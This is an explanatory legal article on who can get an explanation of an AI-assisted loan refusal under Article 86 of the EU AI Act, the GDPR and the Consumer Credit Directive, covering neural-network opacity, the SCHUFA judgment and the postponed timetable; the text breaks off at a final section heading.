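# The right to an explanation under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, and whether neural networks can meet it

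## What is the right to an explanation, and why are neural networks a problem for it?

The right to an explanation is a person's right to learn the reasons for a decision made about them with the help of a computer system. Its newest form in the European Union is Article 86 of the AI Act, a regulation adopted in 2024. For example, a woman applies for a consumer loan. The lender uses an AI system to estimate how likely she is to repay, then turns her down, and she asks why.

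Article 86 addresses questions like hers. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, the EU's online version of the text, an affected person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's "main elements". The lender has to tell her what the system did, such as whether its score settled the matter or a clerk weighed it against other things, and what the refusal was mainly based on. The right covers only decisions that have serious effects and are based on certain high-risk AI systems. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, which matters for loans.

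The Act calls the lender the deployer, the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. The provider is the company that developed the system and sells it under its own name. A lender that builds its own system is both, but a lender that buys one owes the applicant an explanation of a system it did not make. The Act requires the provider to help, but Górski (2026) points out in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that the provider's duties concern what the deployer needs to interpret the output and do not extend directly to the consumer.

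An explanation is useful to the applicant mostly because she can act on it. She may find that the lender had her income wrong, or she may suspect discrimination and want grounds for a complaint. In *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC also argues that companies have power over the people they score because only the companies know how the scoring works, and that a duty to explain narrows this gap.

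### The quarrel over the GDPR

Lawyers first looked for such a right in data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), adopted by the EU in 2016 and applied since May 2018, restricts solely automated decisions (those made without meaningful human involvement) that have legal or similarly significant effects. Goodman and Flaxman (2016), in *European Union regulations on algorithmic decision-making and a "right to explanation"*, told machine learning researchers that the regulation would "effectively create" a right to ask for an explanation of an algorithmic decision about oneself. The press quickly picked up the claim, but the legal argument behind it was short.

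Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, replied that the GDPR contains no such right. They first distinguished explaining how a system works in general from explaining a specific decision, a distinction that has outlasted the dispute. In their example of credit scoring, a lender can tell every applicant before any decision what kinds of data the system considers and what the score is for. It can tell an applicant what score she got, which of her data counted and how heavily only after the decision. Computer scientists call an explanation of the whole system global and an explanation of a single decision local. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts require from explanations under the GDPR, uses the same terms.

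Wachter and colleagues found that the GDPR's binding text gives only a right to a general account of how a system works. Articles 13 and 14 require "meaningful information about the logic involved", but the lender has to supply it when it collects the data, before there is a decision to explain. Article 22's list of safeguards for people subject to automated decisions includes human intervention, a chance to give their view and a chance to contest the outcome, but not an explanation. The explanation appears in Recital 71, part of the preamble. Courts use recitals to interpret a law, but a recital creates no duty by itself. The omission from Article 22 looks deliberate. The European Parliament's 2013 draft had put the explanation in the binding article, the Council of member state governments proposed moving it to a recital, and the final text followed the Council's proposal.

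Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, were nearly as sceptical. They read Article 22 as mainly a right to stop the processing unless a human reviews the decision, and they called the articles and recitals together a "strange mishmash" that member states might interpret differently.

Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, thought that the sceptics' reading departed from the plain wording of the law. They reasoned that if a company must give people meaningful information about the logic of a decision, those people have a right to an explanation, whatever it is called. The information has to be meaningful to the applicant, who presumably has no technical training, and good enough for her to act on, for instance by working out whether she has a discrimination claim.

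They also disputed the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. A trained model generally gives the same output for the same input, so anyone who can fully explain the system can also explain what it did with one applicant's data. This argument is correct, and it is conclusive for a simple model. It is much less conclusive for a neural network, because the only full description of the network may be one that nobody can understand.

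Wachter and colleagues had the stronger case on the drafting history, but the law has moved towards Selbst and Powles. In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, the EU's Court of Justice found a right in the GDPR to an explanation of specific automated decisions, as Radtke reports in *Right to explanation*. Selbst and Powles had set technical feasibility aside, remarking only that if the law requires something a technology cannot provide, nobody can use that technology for the purpose without breaking or changing the law.

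### A late arrival in the AI Act

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act gave no rights to the people affected by AI systems. According to AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), the Commission expected testing, risk management and human oversight to prevent most harm, and transparency requirements to secure redress for the rest. *The explanation dialogues* covers only the GDPR because the draft Act made no direct reference to an individual right to explanation when the study was designed.

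The European Parliament added a right to an explanation in June 2023, as part of a package of amendments. Its *Artificial Intelligence Act* file records a vote of 499 to 28, with 93 abstentions. EUR-Lex, the EU's database of legal texts, reproduces the right as Article 68c. It covered "the main parameters of the decision taken and the related input data", so the refused applicant could have asked to see the facts about her that went into the assessment. The final text has "main elements" in place of "main parameters" and leaves out the input data.

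The negotiators improved the text on another point. As late as February 2024, the draft gave people a right to request an explanation but did not mention a right to get one. Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation* compares this to the right everyone already has to request that Google pay off their mortgage. The final Article 86 gives people a right to "obtain" an explanation. Few people seem to have followed these changes closely. According to AlgoSoc, the right entered the Act "relatively quietly" during heated arguments over prohibited uses and generative AI.

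### A scorecard and a neural network

Whether a lender can give a useful explanation depends largely on what produced the score. Lenders have traditionally used a scorecard, which is a list of questions with points for each answer and a pass mark. Here is one with invented figures, filled in for the applicant.

| Question | Her answer | Her points | Most points possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income | €2,100 | 25 | 40 |
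| Share of income that goes to existing debts | 30% | 20 | 35 |
| Time in current job | 8 months | 5 | 25 |
| Missed payments in the last two years | None | 30 | 30 |
| Total | | 80 | 130 |

The lender refuses her because she fell five points short of the pass mark of 85. She missed 50 of the available points, 20 of them because of her short time in the job. If the card gives 15 points to anyone who has held a job for between one and five years, she will pass in four months, provided nothing else changes. The lender needs no other tool to explain this, because a scorecard is an interpretable model, which means a person can read its rule as the explanation.

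A neural network takes in the same sort of facts as numbers and passes them through layers of small calculating units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is to pass on a positive sum unchanged and to replace a negative one with zero. For inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ and a constant *b*, the unit's output is

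max(0, *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ).

These outputs become the inputs of the next layer, and the last layer produces a score, such as an estimated probability that the applicant will default. Software, not a loan officer, sets the weights, which start out more or less random. During training, the software compares the network's scores with the outcomes of thousands of past loans and repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, until the scores fit those outcomes well.

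Printing a neural network's weights would not explain a lender's decision as printing a scorecard would. Consider a toy network with two inputs, the applicant's debt *d* and her time in the job *t*, both on a scale from 0 to 1. One unit computes *A* = max(0, *d* − *t*), another computes *B* = max(0, *d* + *t* − 1), and the risk score is 2*A* − *B*, with higher scores worse. For someone new in her job, with *d* = 0.6 and *t* = 0.1, the score is 1.0. If her debt rises to 0.7, the score rises to 1.2. For someone with the same initial debt but a long time in the job, *t* = 0.9, the score is −0.5, and the same rise in debt lowers it to −0.6. Debt has a weight of 1 in both units, so neither applicant could learn from either weight alone whether more debt would raise or lower her score.

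A patient reader can still work out everything a network with two units does. But even a modest network with 50 inputs and two layers of 100 units has 15,301 weights and constants, and every input reaches the score along thousands of paths that switch on and off depending on the other inputs. The lender may have every number on file and still have no way to get from those numbers to a statement of the form "we refused you because". Goodman and Flaxman saw neural networks as perhaps the hardest case for the right, and asked "what hope is there" of explaining their weights. They drew on an earlier analysis by Jenna Burrell, which separated deliberate secrecy and a lack of technical training from a third barrier, the mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many dimensions and the way people reason. Disclosure rules can deal with secrecy, and plain language helps with missing training,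 but neither does much about the mismatch.

Another difficulty is that training finds what was associated with default in the past, but not why. The same is true of the scorecard if its points come from statistics. A model may count a short time in a job against an applicant without representing the idea that new employees are easier to dismiss. If the lender gives that as its reason, it is adding an explanation that the model does not contain.

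Even an interpretable model can fail to show what decided a case. Goodman and Flaxman simulated a lender that used logistic regression, a standard statistical model that Górski counts as interpretable. Every simulated applicant, white or non-white, had a 95% chance of repaying. As a precaution, the lender offered a loan only if the lower end of the model's 95% confidence interval for repayment was above 90%. In samples of 500 people, white applicants always got loans. Non-white applicants got none when they made up less than about 30% of the population, because the sample included too few of them for a precise estimate. An honest explanation to one of them would have had to mention the shortage of data on non-white applicants and the lender's cautious rule, neither of which is a fact about the person.

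### Faithful and plausible explanations

A lender that wants to keep its neural network can try a post-hoc explanation, which uses a separate method to analyze the model's output and explain it without changing the model. Górski gives examples of such explanations: the applicant's age of 55 contributed 40% towards the rejection, or the lender would have approved her at 50 or younger. Either explanation is far easier to understand than 15,301 numbers, but it can be wrong because it comes from a separate calculation about the model's own.

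So an explanation should be judged separately on its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reports what produced the output, and its plausibility, meaning how convincing it sounds to a person. Suppose the network lowered the applicant's score because of her postcode, but the lender writes that she was refused because she had been in her job for only eight months. That explanation is plausible, since lenders do consider time in a job, but it is unfaithful. She may wait until she has been there a year, apply again and be refused again. She will also never learn that she could have complained about the use of her postcode, which can stand in for ethnic origin. A printout of all the network's weights would be perfectly faithful but useless to her.

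Article 86 contains neither word. Its requirement that explanations be "clear" and "meaningful" could, read loosely, be met by any letter that the applicant understands and accepts. Selbst and Powles's test for the GDPR is that the information must let a person exercise her rights. That test supports a stricter reading of Article 86, because she cannot contest the real grounds of a refusal if the letter gives her different ones.

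### When a language model does the assessing

The networks described so far do one job. A large language model (LLM), the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is trained to predict text. Given a passage, it computes how likely each possible next word or piece of a word is, adds one of them to the passage, and repeats. A lender can give it the loan application, the bank statements and a page of instructions, and ask for a score or a written recommendation.

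Using an LLM changes the problem in several ways. An LLM has billions of weights, where the credit network had thousands. A credit network has a fixed list of inputs, so one can at least ask what each contributed, but an LLM reads free text, where the tone of a covering letter or the order of the documents might affect the result. Its weights come mostly from training on text of every kind and need not depend on the lender's own record of repaid and defaulted loans. The software also usually picks each next word partly at random, so it can recommend approving an application on one run and refusing the same application on another. In 2017, Selbst and Powles relied on models giving the same output for the same input, though they acknowledged in a footnote that a use for randomised outputs might emerge.

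Unlike a scoring network, an LLM can also answer when the lender asks why it recommended a refusal. The answer is well written and refers to the applicant's circumstances. But the LLM produces it by predicting text, just as it produced the recommendation, and nothing in that process guarantees that the reasons it gives are the ones that led to the recommendation.

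## Who can demand an explanation under Article 86, from whom and from when?

Under Article 86(1), the refused applicant has a right to an explanation only if her case meets every condition. She must be an "affected person". The deployer must have taken the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must have legal effects or affect her in a similarly significant way, and she must consider that it has an adverse impact on her health, safety or fundamental rights. A refused consumer loan meets most of these conditions easily. It is harder to say when the right applies, because a 2026 amendment postponed the rules on high-risk systems but not Article 86.

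### The conditions, applied to the loan

The Act does not define "affected person", but a woman who lives in the EU and applies in her own name fits any reasonable definition. If her company applied instead, she would fail a later condition, because the credit entry in Annex III covers only systems that assess natural persons (human beings, not companies). The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) place her outside the entry even if the bank checks her own creditworthiness to back the company's loan, because the company is the main beneficiary.

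A rejected loan applicant addresses her request to the deployer, which is simple if the lender runs the scoring system itself. But a lender can also buy a finished score from a credit agency. The European Commission gives this arrangement as an example of a high-risk use and treats the agency as the deployer. Read literally, Article 86 then gives her no claim against either company, because the one that deployed the system is not the one that refused the loan. A court could give her a claim by treating the score itself as a decision, as the EU's Court of Justice has done under the GDPR, or by finding that a lender who orders a score is using the system under its own authority.

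The words "on the basis of" cover more decisions than the GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions. A clerk who reads the score, looks through the payslips and then refuses the loan has still decided on the basis of the output. How much the output has to matter is unsettled. Article 86 sets no threshold, but Recital 171 in the Act's preamble refers to decisions "based mainly upon" the output. A lender could therefore argue that its clerk relied mainly on the payslips. The applicant cannot check this without knowing what part the system played, which is one of the things Article 86 entitles her to learn. A lender that rejects her request because the score was unimportant should at least have to describe the system's role. Otherwise it could defeat the right by asserting that the score didn't matter.

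Annex III lists uses in eight areas, including recruitment, education, public benefits, asylum and credit. Article 86 excludes point 2 of the list, which covers critical infrastructure such as road traffic and the supply of water, gas and electricity.

Refusing her a loan probably has no legal effect in the strict sense, because nobody has a general right to a loan. It can still affect her in a similarly significant way. The GDPR uses almost the same phrase, and its Recital 71 gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Refusing a loan for a car she needs to get to work clearly qualifies, though refusing an instalment plan for headphones might not.

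The last condition depends on her own view. The text on the AI Act Service Desk reads "in a way that they consider", so she does not have to prove discrimination to get the facts that might reveal it. The harm must still concern health, safety or fundamental rights, and a shortage of money is not in itself a breach of a fundamental right, so it would help her to mention discrimination or the protection of her personal data in her request. Courts have yet to decide whether a lender may refuse her request because her view is unreasonable.

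Article 86(2) allows other EU or national laws to make exceptions. A likely exception is the ban on telling customers that a bank has reported them on suspicion of money laundering. Article 86(3) gives precedence to other EU law, so little of the right may apply to loan decisions.

### Which credit systems count

Point 5(b) of Annex III covers AI systems for evaluating the creditworthiness of natural persons or establishing their credit score, except those used to detect financial fraud. Whether a system is covered depends on its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The European Commission takes creditworthiness to mean a person's ability and willingness to pay, and it accepts a number, a ranking or a label as a score. An LLM that marks an application "high risk" therefore produces a credit score. A system that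 only sets the interest rate is not covered, even if it uses a credit score, but one that also assesses the applicant is covered.

The fraud exception could leave her with no right to an explanation under Article 86. Suppose software for detecting forged documents wrongly flags her bank statement as altered, and the lender refuses the loan for that reason. According to the European Commission, a system whose main purpose is fraud detection stays outside point 5(b) even if the lender uses its output in the credit assessment.

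The Commission also leaves out "special loans, such as leisure/travel loans", which it does not regard as essential services. Point 5(b) has no such limit; the Commission takes it from the heading of point 5, which refers to essential private services, and from Recital 58. This is a weak basis for taking rights away from someone who wants to borrow for a holiday, since the risk of discrimination is the same. The draft does narrow the exclusion, because a system intended for both essential and non-essential loans is high-risk, and a provider that wants to avoid this has to show that its system is solely for non-essential loans. A lender that uses one model for all its personal loans therefore cannot rely on the exclusion when an applicant wants a holiday loan.

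Providers rarely design general-purpose LLMs for credit scoring. In the general part of the draft, the European Commission nevertheless treats high-risk uses as intended if the provider presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote them.

If the provider excludes credit scoring and the lender uses the LLM for it anyway, the lender can become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. The original provider would normally have to supply documentation and technical access. But under the amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), that duty does not apply if the original provider clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. The lender could then have to explain a model whose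 developer has no duty to help it under that rule. A separate paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and access needed, but it is unclear how much this would help a lender that broke the supplier's terms.

### Exemptions and human involvement

Article 6(3) exempts some systems that would otherwise count as high-risk, on the theory that they do not materially influence decisions. The provider has to show that its system does one of four things:

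- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment, for instance by indexing files.

The provider judges for itself whether the exemption applies, writes down its reasons and registers the system in an EU database. Supervisory authorities can overrule the provider's judgment. If the exemption holds, the system is not high-risk, so Article 86 does not apply.

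A provider cannot exempt a system that performs profiling, which means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person such as her economic situation, reliability or behaviour. Estimating whether the applicant will repay is clearly profiling, so the scoring model does not qualify for an exemption, even if a clerk carefully reviews each score.

The European Commission insists that human involvement does not change a system's purpose, so it does not affect whether Annex III covers the system. It can only help a provider show that the system's task is narrow or preparatory. Giving a specific recommendation on a case is neither, so an LLM that writes "recommend refusal" is high-risk even if a clerk signs every letter.

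An LLM that only summarises the applicant's bank statements is harder to classify. The Commission would exempt a system that summarises medical reports for an official deciding on healthcare benefits, provided the official reviews the relevant information in the reports. A loan summary might also be exempt if it included only facts, such as the date her salary arrives. Describing her spending as erratic would be an evaluation of her behaviour, which looks like profiling. If the clerk read only the summary, the LLM's output would also determine which evidence the clerk saw.

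A lender also cannot avoid the rules by dividing the work among several systems. If the joint output of several systems, including AI agents that act together, materially influences a decision, the European Commission treats them as one system, and the exemptions do not cover the separate parts. Suppose an LLM misreads a payslip as showing €1,200 instead of €2,100 a month, and a separate model then correctly scores the wrong figure. An explanation of the scoring model alone would not reveal the error. Treating the two as one system makes the LLM part of the high-risk system, though it is hard to see how this fits with the Commission's generous treatment of fraud detection. Procedural tools stay outside the high-risk system only if they are genuinely separable and their results do not materially influence how the lender examines the case.

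All of this may change, because the guidelines the Commission published on 19 May 2026 are only a draft. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reported in August that the final version was due by the end of the year. It had not appeared by early December. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

### Does the right apply yet?

The Act takes effect in stages. Most of it, including the rules for Annex III systems, was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that date the amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force. The European Parliament and Council explain in its recitals that technical standards and national authorities were late, and they postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The amended timetable in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* gives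 these dates for Annex III systems:

| Provision | Place in the Act | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 6, classification as high-risk | Chapter III, Section 1 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 13, provider's information for the lender | Chapter III, Section 2 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 26, lender's duties, including notice to the applicant | Chapter III, Section 3 | 2 December 2027 |
| Article 85, complaints | Chapter IX | 2 August 2026 |
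| Article 86, explanation | Chapter IX | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 99, penalties | Chapter XII | 2 August 2025 |

On one reading, the applicant has had her right to an explanation since August 2026. Article 113 sets a general date and lists exceptions, which do not include Article 86. The legislators rewrote Articles 75 to 77 in the same chapter, so they could easily have postponed Article 86 too. Their reasons for the delay also apply poorly to Article 86, since a lender can explain its own decision without waiting for a European technical standard.

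On the other reading, the right exists but has nothing to apply to yet. Article 86 covers decisions that rest on a "high-risk AI system", and Article 6 determines which systems are high-risk. Annex III lists credit models, but until December 2027 no rule that applies makes them high-risk. Article 6 also contains the exemptions. If Article 86 applied without them, the right would be wider in 2026 than in 2028, and nothing suggests that the legislators wanted this. A supporter of immediate application can answer that Article 6 can define a term before it imposes any duties. Article 113 uses the category this way when it sets a date for systems "classified as high-risk pursuant to Article 6(2)".

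No official body seems to have settled the question. The Slovenian communications regulator, AKOS, comes closest. Its *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* describes the postponed provisions as those "defining the legal framework for high-risk AI systems", which fits the view that the right has nothing to apply to yet, but the remark is not about Article 86. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, does not mention Article 86 in any of its seven milestones. The Austrian Social Affairs Ministry commissioned a manual on the right, the Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center's *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), but it predates the amendment that created the problem.

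### Systems already in use

The question is close on those provisions alone, but Article 111(2), the transitional rule for older systems, tips the balance against the applicant. Under that rule, as amended by the European Parliament and Council, the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems that came into use before "the date of application of Chapter III" only if those systems undergo significant design changes on or after that date. The phrase is imprecise, because one section of Chapter III has applied since 2025, but for credit systems it presumably refers to 2 December 2027. Every system that lenders use to refuse loans today came into use before then.

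The applicant's lawyer could argue that this grace period concerns only product requirements, since the recital explaining it mentions additional obligations, requirements and certification. But the text exempts operators from "this Regulation", except for the ban on prohibited practices. An applicant refused in December 2026 therefore probably cannot rely on Article 86, whichever reading of Article 113 is right.

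She may not be able to rely on it in 2029 either. According to the recital, the grace period depends on when the first unit of a given type and model came onto the market. If a vendor sells its first copy of a scoring product in 2027, a lender that installs the same product in 2029 still benefits from the grace period, as long as the design has not changed. Another applicant, refused on the same day by a lender using a newer product, could demand an explanation.

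Much will depend on what counts as a significant change. Recital 177 equates it with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly by whether the provider foresaw the change in its initial conformity assessment, the check it must carry out before selling a high-risk system. An older credit model may never have had this assessment, so it's unclear whether retraining it every year on new loans would count. Replacing a system's LLM with a different one probably would. Systems intended for use by public authorities have a fixed deadline of 2 August 2030, which would help someone refused by a public loan scheme.

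### If the lender does not answer

The applicant first has to know that an AI system was involved in the decision. Article 26 requires a deployer to tell people when it uses an Annex III system to make, or help make, decisions about them, and Recital 93 adds that the notice should mention the right to an explanation. The deployer must also keep the system's automatically generated logs, generally for at least six months. Logs are especially important for an LLM, because its recommendation can vary between runs.

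Article 13 requires the provider's instructions to help the lender interpret the system's output and, "where applicable", to describe the system's capacity to provide information relevant to explaining that output. The qualifier "where applicable" may let the provider of an opaque network supply very little. None of these duties applies before December 2027, so even if Article 86 applies now, the AI Act does not yet require the lender to tell her that an AI system assessed her.

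If the lender ignores her request, she can complain under Article 85 to a market surveillance authority, which for a bank's credit systems is normally the national financial supervisor. The authority must take complaints into account, but Article 85 does not entitle her to a ruling or to the explanation. She can also try a national court, since Article 85 leaves other remedies open, and consumer organisations can bring representative actions over breaches of the Act. National preparations have been slow. After the amendment's publication, the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* listed only five countries that had formally notified the Commission of their contact points: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania.

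Article 99(4) sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the provisions it lists, which include Article 26 but not Article 86. Once the postponed rules apply, a lender could therefore face such a fine for failing to tell the applicant about the AI system, but not for refusing to explain the decision. National law determines the penalty for that refusal. The European Parliament and Council reworded Article 99(1) so that member states must provide penalties for "any infringement" of the Act, but a state may choose a warning or a small fine.

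The amendment is stricter for systems that the Commission's AI Office supervises, which include many whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The AI Office can impose the higher fines for a breach of any applicable provision, even one that Article 99(4) does not list. Its powers extend to a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same corporate group, and they do not cover systems that financial institutions provide under their own supervisors. A technology company that screened job applicants with its own LLM and refused to explain a rejection could therefore face a fine of 3% of its turnover, while a bank that refused to explain a loan decision would face only whatever penalty its own country had set.

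## Which law covers a refused loan: the AI Act, the GDPR or consumer credit law?

An applicant who meets every condition in Article 86(1) may still have to rely on a different law, because the right to an explanation applies "only to the extent" that other EU law does not already provide it (Article 86(3), AI Act Service Desk text). For a consumer loan, two other laws could provide it. The GDPR entitles people to information about solely automated decisions. The new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026, entitles borrowers to an explanation whenever the lender's assessment involves automated processing.

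The words "to the extent" suggest that another law can displace only part of Article 86. If that law entitles the applicant to learn the AI system's role but not the main elements of the decision, Article 86 should still entitle her to learn those elements. A lender that relies on the GDPR's rules on automated decisions to dismiss her request would therefore have to show that she can get the same information under those rules in her own case, not just that the rules exist.

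### What the GDPR offers after a refusal

Article 15 of the GDPR is more useful than Articles 13 and 14 to someone already refused a loan, because she can invoke it at any time. It gives her access to her personal data. If the decision was solely automated, she is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing. In the Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, summarised by the law firm Arthur Cox (2025), the Court of Justice explained how much that information must include.

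The right to the extra information depends on Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

Much therefore depends on the word "solely". Suppose a credit agency calculates an applicant's score and a bank refuses her a loan because of it. The agency can say that it only calculated the score, and the bank can say that its staff made the decision. If both are right, the decision was not solely automated, and neither company has to explain the logic to her.

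### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, sells predictions of how people will behave, such as whether they will repay a loan. It assigns each person to a group with comparable characteristics and assumes that they will behave as others in the group have. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified in court as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA.

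OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but refused to reveal the factors it had used or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

She complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse in October 2018. The commissioner rejected the complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) whether a score could itself be a solely automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that it could.

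The judges worked through the three conditions in Article 22(1). First, there has to be a decision, a word the GDPR does not define. Under Recital 71, a decision "may include a measure", and the judges considered the concept broad enough to cover the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Second, the decision must rest solely on automated processing. This was easy to establish once they treated the score as the decision, since SCHUFA's computers had produced it. Third, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refuse a loan if the score is too low, so the judges concluded that such a score significantly affects the applicant, even though the bank sends the refusal.

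Treating the score as a decision was the contentious step. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, points out that the judges based it on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders use scores. The judges had a good practical reason for their reading, even though an estimate of whether someone will repay a loan is not, in ordinary language, a decision about it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could not get the information from SCHUFA, which would not have made one, or from the bank, because banks generally do not know how the agency calculated the score. Companies could then escape Article 22 by having one firm calculate the score and another refuse the loan.

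In the judgment, the CJEU also treats Article 22(1) as a prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it, so an agency whose scores play a determining role needs one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court doubted that the German provision on scoring qualified as one, because it regulated the use of scores and not their creation. The CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to examine that question, as the law firm Heuking noted in *ECJ rules on Schufa scoring* (2023).

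It is still unclear how strongly a lender must rely on a score. Suppose a bank refuses 970 of every 1,000 applicants who score below a certain level. That looks like the situation in the judgment. If its clerks instead study the payslips and approve 300 of the 1,000, the score still matters a great deal, but it is much harder to call it decisive. An applicant who has only her own refusal letter cannot tell which kind of bank she is dealing with.

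### The Consumer Credit Directive

Consumer credit law avoids this problem. Article 18(8) of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), the Consumer Credit Directive, covers every creditworthiness assessment that "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". The processing need not be decisive or use AI, so a scorecard in a spreadsheet should count. The applicant also doesn't have to show a significant effect or a threat to her fundamental rights.

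The applicant can demand "a clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, which has to cover the logic and risks of the automated processing, its significance and its effects on the decision. She can also give her own view and request a review of the assessment and the refusal. The directive describes all of this as "human intervention", so a lender that lets a chatbot answer her request without involving an employee is probably not complying.

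The lender must inform her of these rights. If it rejects her application, it must tell her so without delay and, where applicable, tell her that it based the assessment on automated processing and how she can contest the decision. She therefore learns that software was involved even while the AI Act's own duty to notify her remains postponed.

A refused borrower makes her request to the lender even if the score came from a credit agency. The CJEU observed that lenders generally lack the information needed to explain such a score, but the Consumer Credit Directive makes the lender responsible for the explanation. A bank that uses an agency's scores will have to get enough information from the agency to explain them, or rely on them less. How much an agency can still withhold from its clients as a trade secret depends, at least at first, on their contracts.

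The directive also helps some people whom Article 86 may leave out. For example, Article 18(8) makes no exception for holiday loans. The directive covers loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages. It may help an applicant whose bank statement a fraud detector has wrongly flagged as forged. Lenders have to verify the information they use to assess creditworthiness, so she could argue that the check was part of the assessment. A lender would reply that it rejected her documents before it assessed anything.

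Article 18 also limits what a lender may consider, so she can check the explanation against those limits. The lender may not use special categories of data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, and may not use social networks as a source. It also may not base the assessment exclusively on her credit history. If the lender admits that it gave its LLM her social media posts, she has grounds for a complaint whether or not the posts changed the result.

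### Which countries have put the directive into law

The directive takes effect through national laws, which member states were supposed to adopt by 20 November 2025 and apply a year later. Austria met the second deadline with its Consumer Credit Act 2026, according to APA-OTS's *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026), a press release from the country's retail association. On 1 October 2026, Jornal Económico's *Bruxelas dá dois meses a Portugal e outros 15 membros para transpôr* (2026) reported that the European Commission had given 16 late countries, including Portugal, two more months to transpose the directive. Spain was also given two months, according to Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026). The two months ended around the beginning of December.

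An applicant in a country without such a law cannot enforce Article 18(8) directly against a private bank, because a directive cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. A court must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, but there may be no suitable law to interpret.

Her case also exposes a gap in Article 86(3). A lender could argue that the directive is EU law and provides the right, so Article 86 does not apply even if her government has not implemented the directive. She could answer that a right she cannot enforce has not been provided. Her answer is better, since the lender's reading would leave her with neither right because of her government's delay. This is mostly theoretical for now, because Article 86 probably does not yet cover the systems that lenders are using.

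### Three ways to refuse the same loan

The table shows how the three laws apply to different versions of the applicant's loan refusal, assuming that her country has transposed the directive and that Article 86 already applies to the system.

| How the refusal came about | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lender's software refuses her automatically | Applies against the lender | Applies against the lender | Gives way |
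| The lender refuses her because of a credit agency's low score | Applies against the agency if the score played a determining role | Applies against the lender | Gives way |
| A loan officer reads an AI recommendation, weighs the evidence and refuses her | Probably gives access to her data only | Applies against the lender | Gives way almost entirely |

If the refusal was fully automatic, she can use both the GDPR and the directive. Article 18(8) has no clause like Article 86(3), so the lender cannot reject a request under one law by pointing to the other. She can also ask which GDPR exception the lender relies on. If the lender claims that an automatic refusal was necessary for a contract, she can object that a clerk could have assessed her application.

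If a credit agency supplied the score, a refused applicant has claims against two companies. Under the GDPR, the agency must tell her how it arrived at the score, and the lender must explain the assessment as a whole. She may need both explanations, because the agency does not know what else the lender considered. The GDPR claim also fills the gap that Article 86 may leave when the agency is the deployer.

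An applicant has a harder time getting an explanation under the GDPR when a loan officer makes the decision. If the officer has the authority to disagree with the system's recommendation and sometimes does, the decision is not solely automated. Article 15 should still entitle the applicant to a copy of her personal data, including a score or an LLM's written recommendation about her, but not to an account of the system's logic.

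If the officer almost always follows the recommendation, the applicant could argue from the SCHUFA judgment that the recommendation was the real decision. AlgoSoc reads the judgment as covering any fully automated part of a decision that plays a determining role. A lender could answer that the CJEU was worried about a gap between two companies, which does not exist when one company both runs the system and refuses the loan. That answer is not very convincing, because it would let a bank avoid Article 22 by building a scoring model instead of buying scores, although the effect on the applicant would be the same.

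Under the consumer credit directive, a loan applicant has a right to an explanation whether or not the loan officer agrees with the software's recommendation, because producing that recommendation is automated processing. She would do well to cite all three laws in one letter, since which one applies depends on facts that only the lender knows.

### Does Article 86 add much?
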